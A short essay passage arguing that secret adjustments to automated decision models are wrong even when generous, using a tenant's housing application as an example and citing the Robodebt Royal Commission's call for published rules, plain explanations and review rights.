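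Secret corrections would be wrong even if they were generous. Suppose a developer secretly adjusted a model to favour applicants whom the public tends to blame. The tenant might keep her flat, but an applicant who lost out could not find out why or object. Nor could the tenant if the next version of the model reversed the adjustment. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies that automate decisions publish their rules, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. Under requirements like these, the tenant could at least find out whether her drinking had counted against her, and tell someone with the power to change the decision that she has since started treatment.
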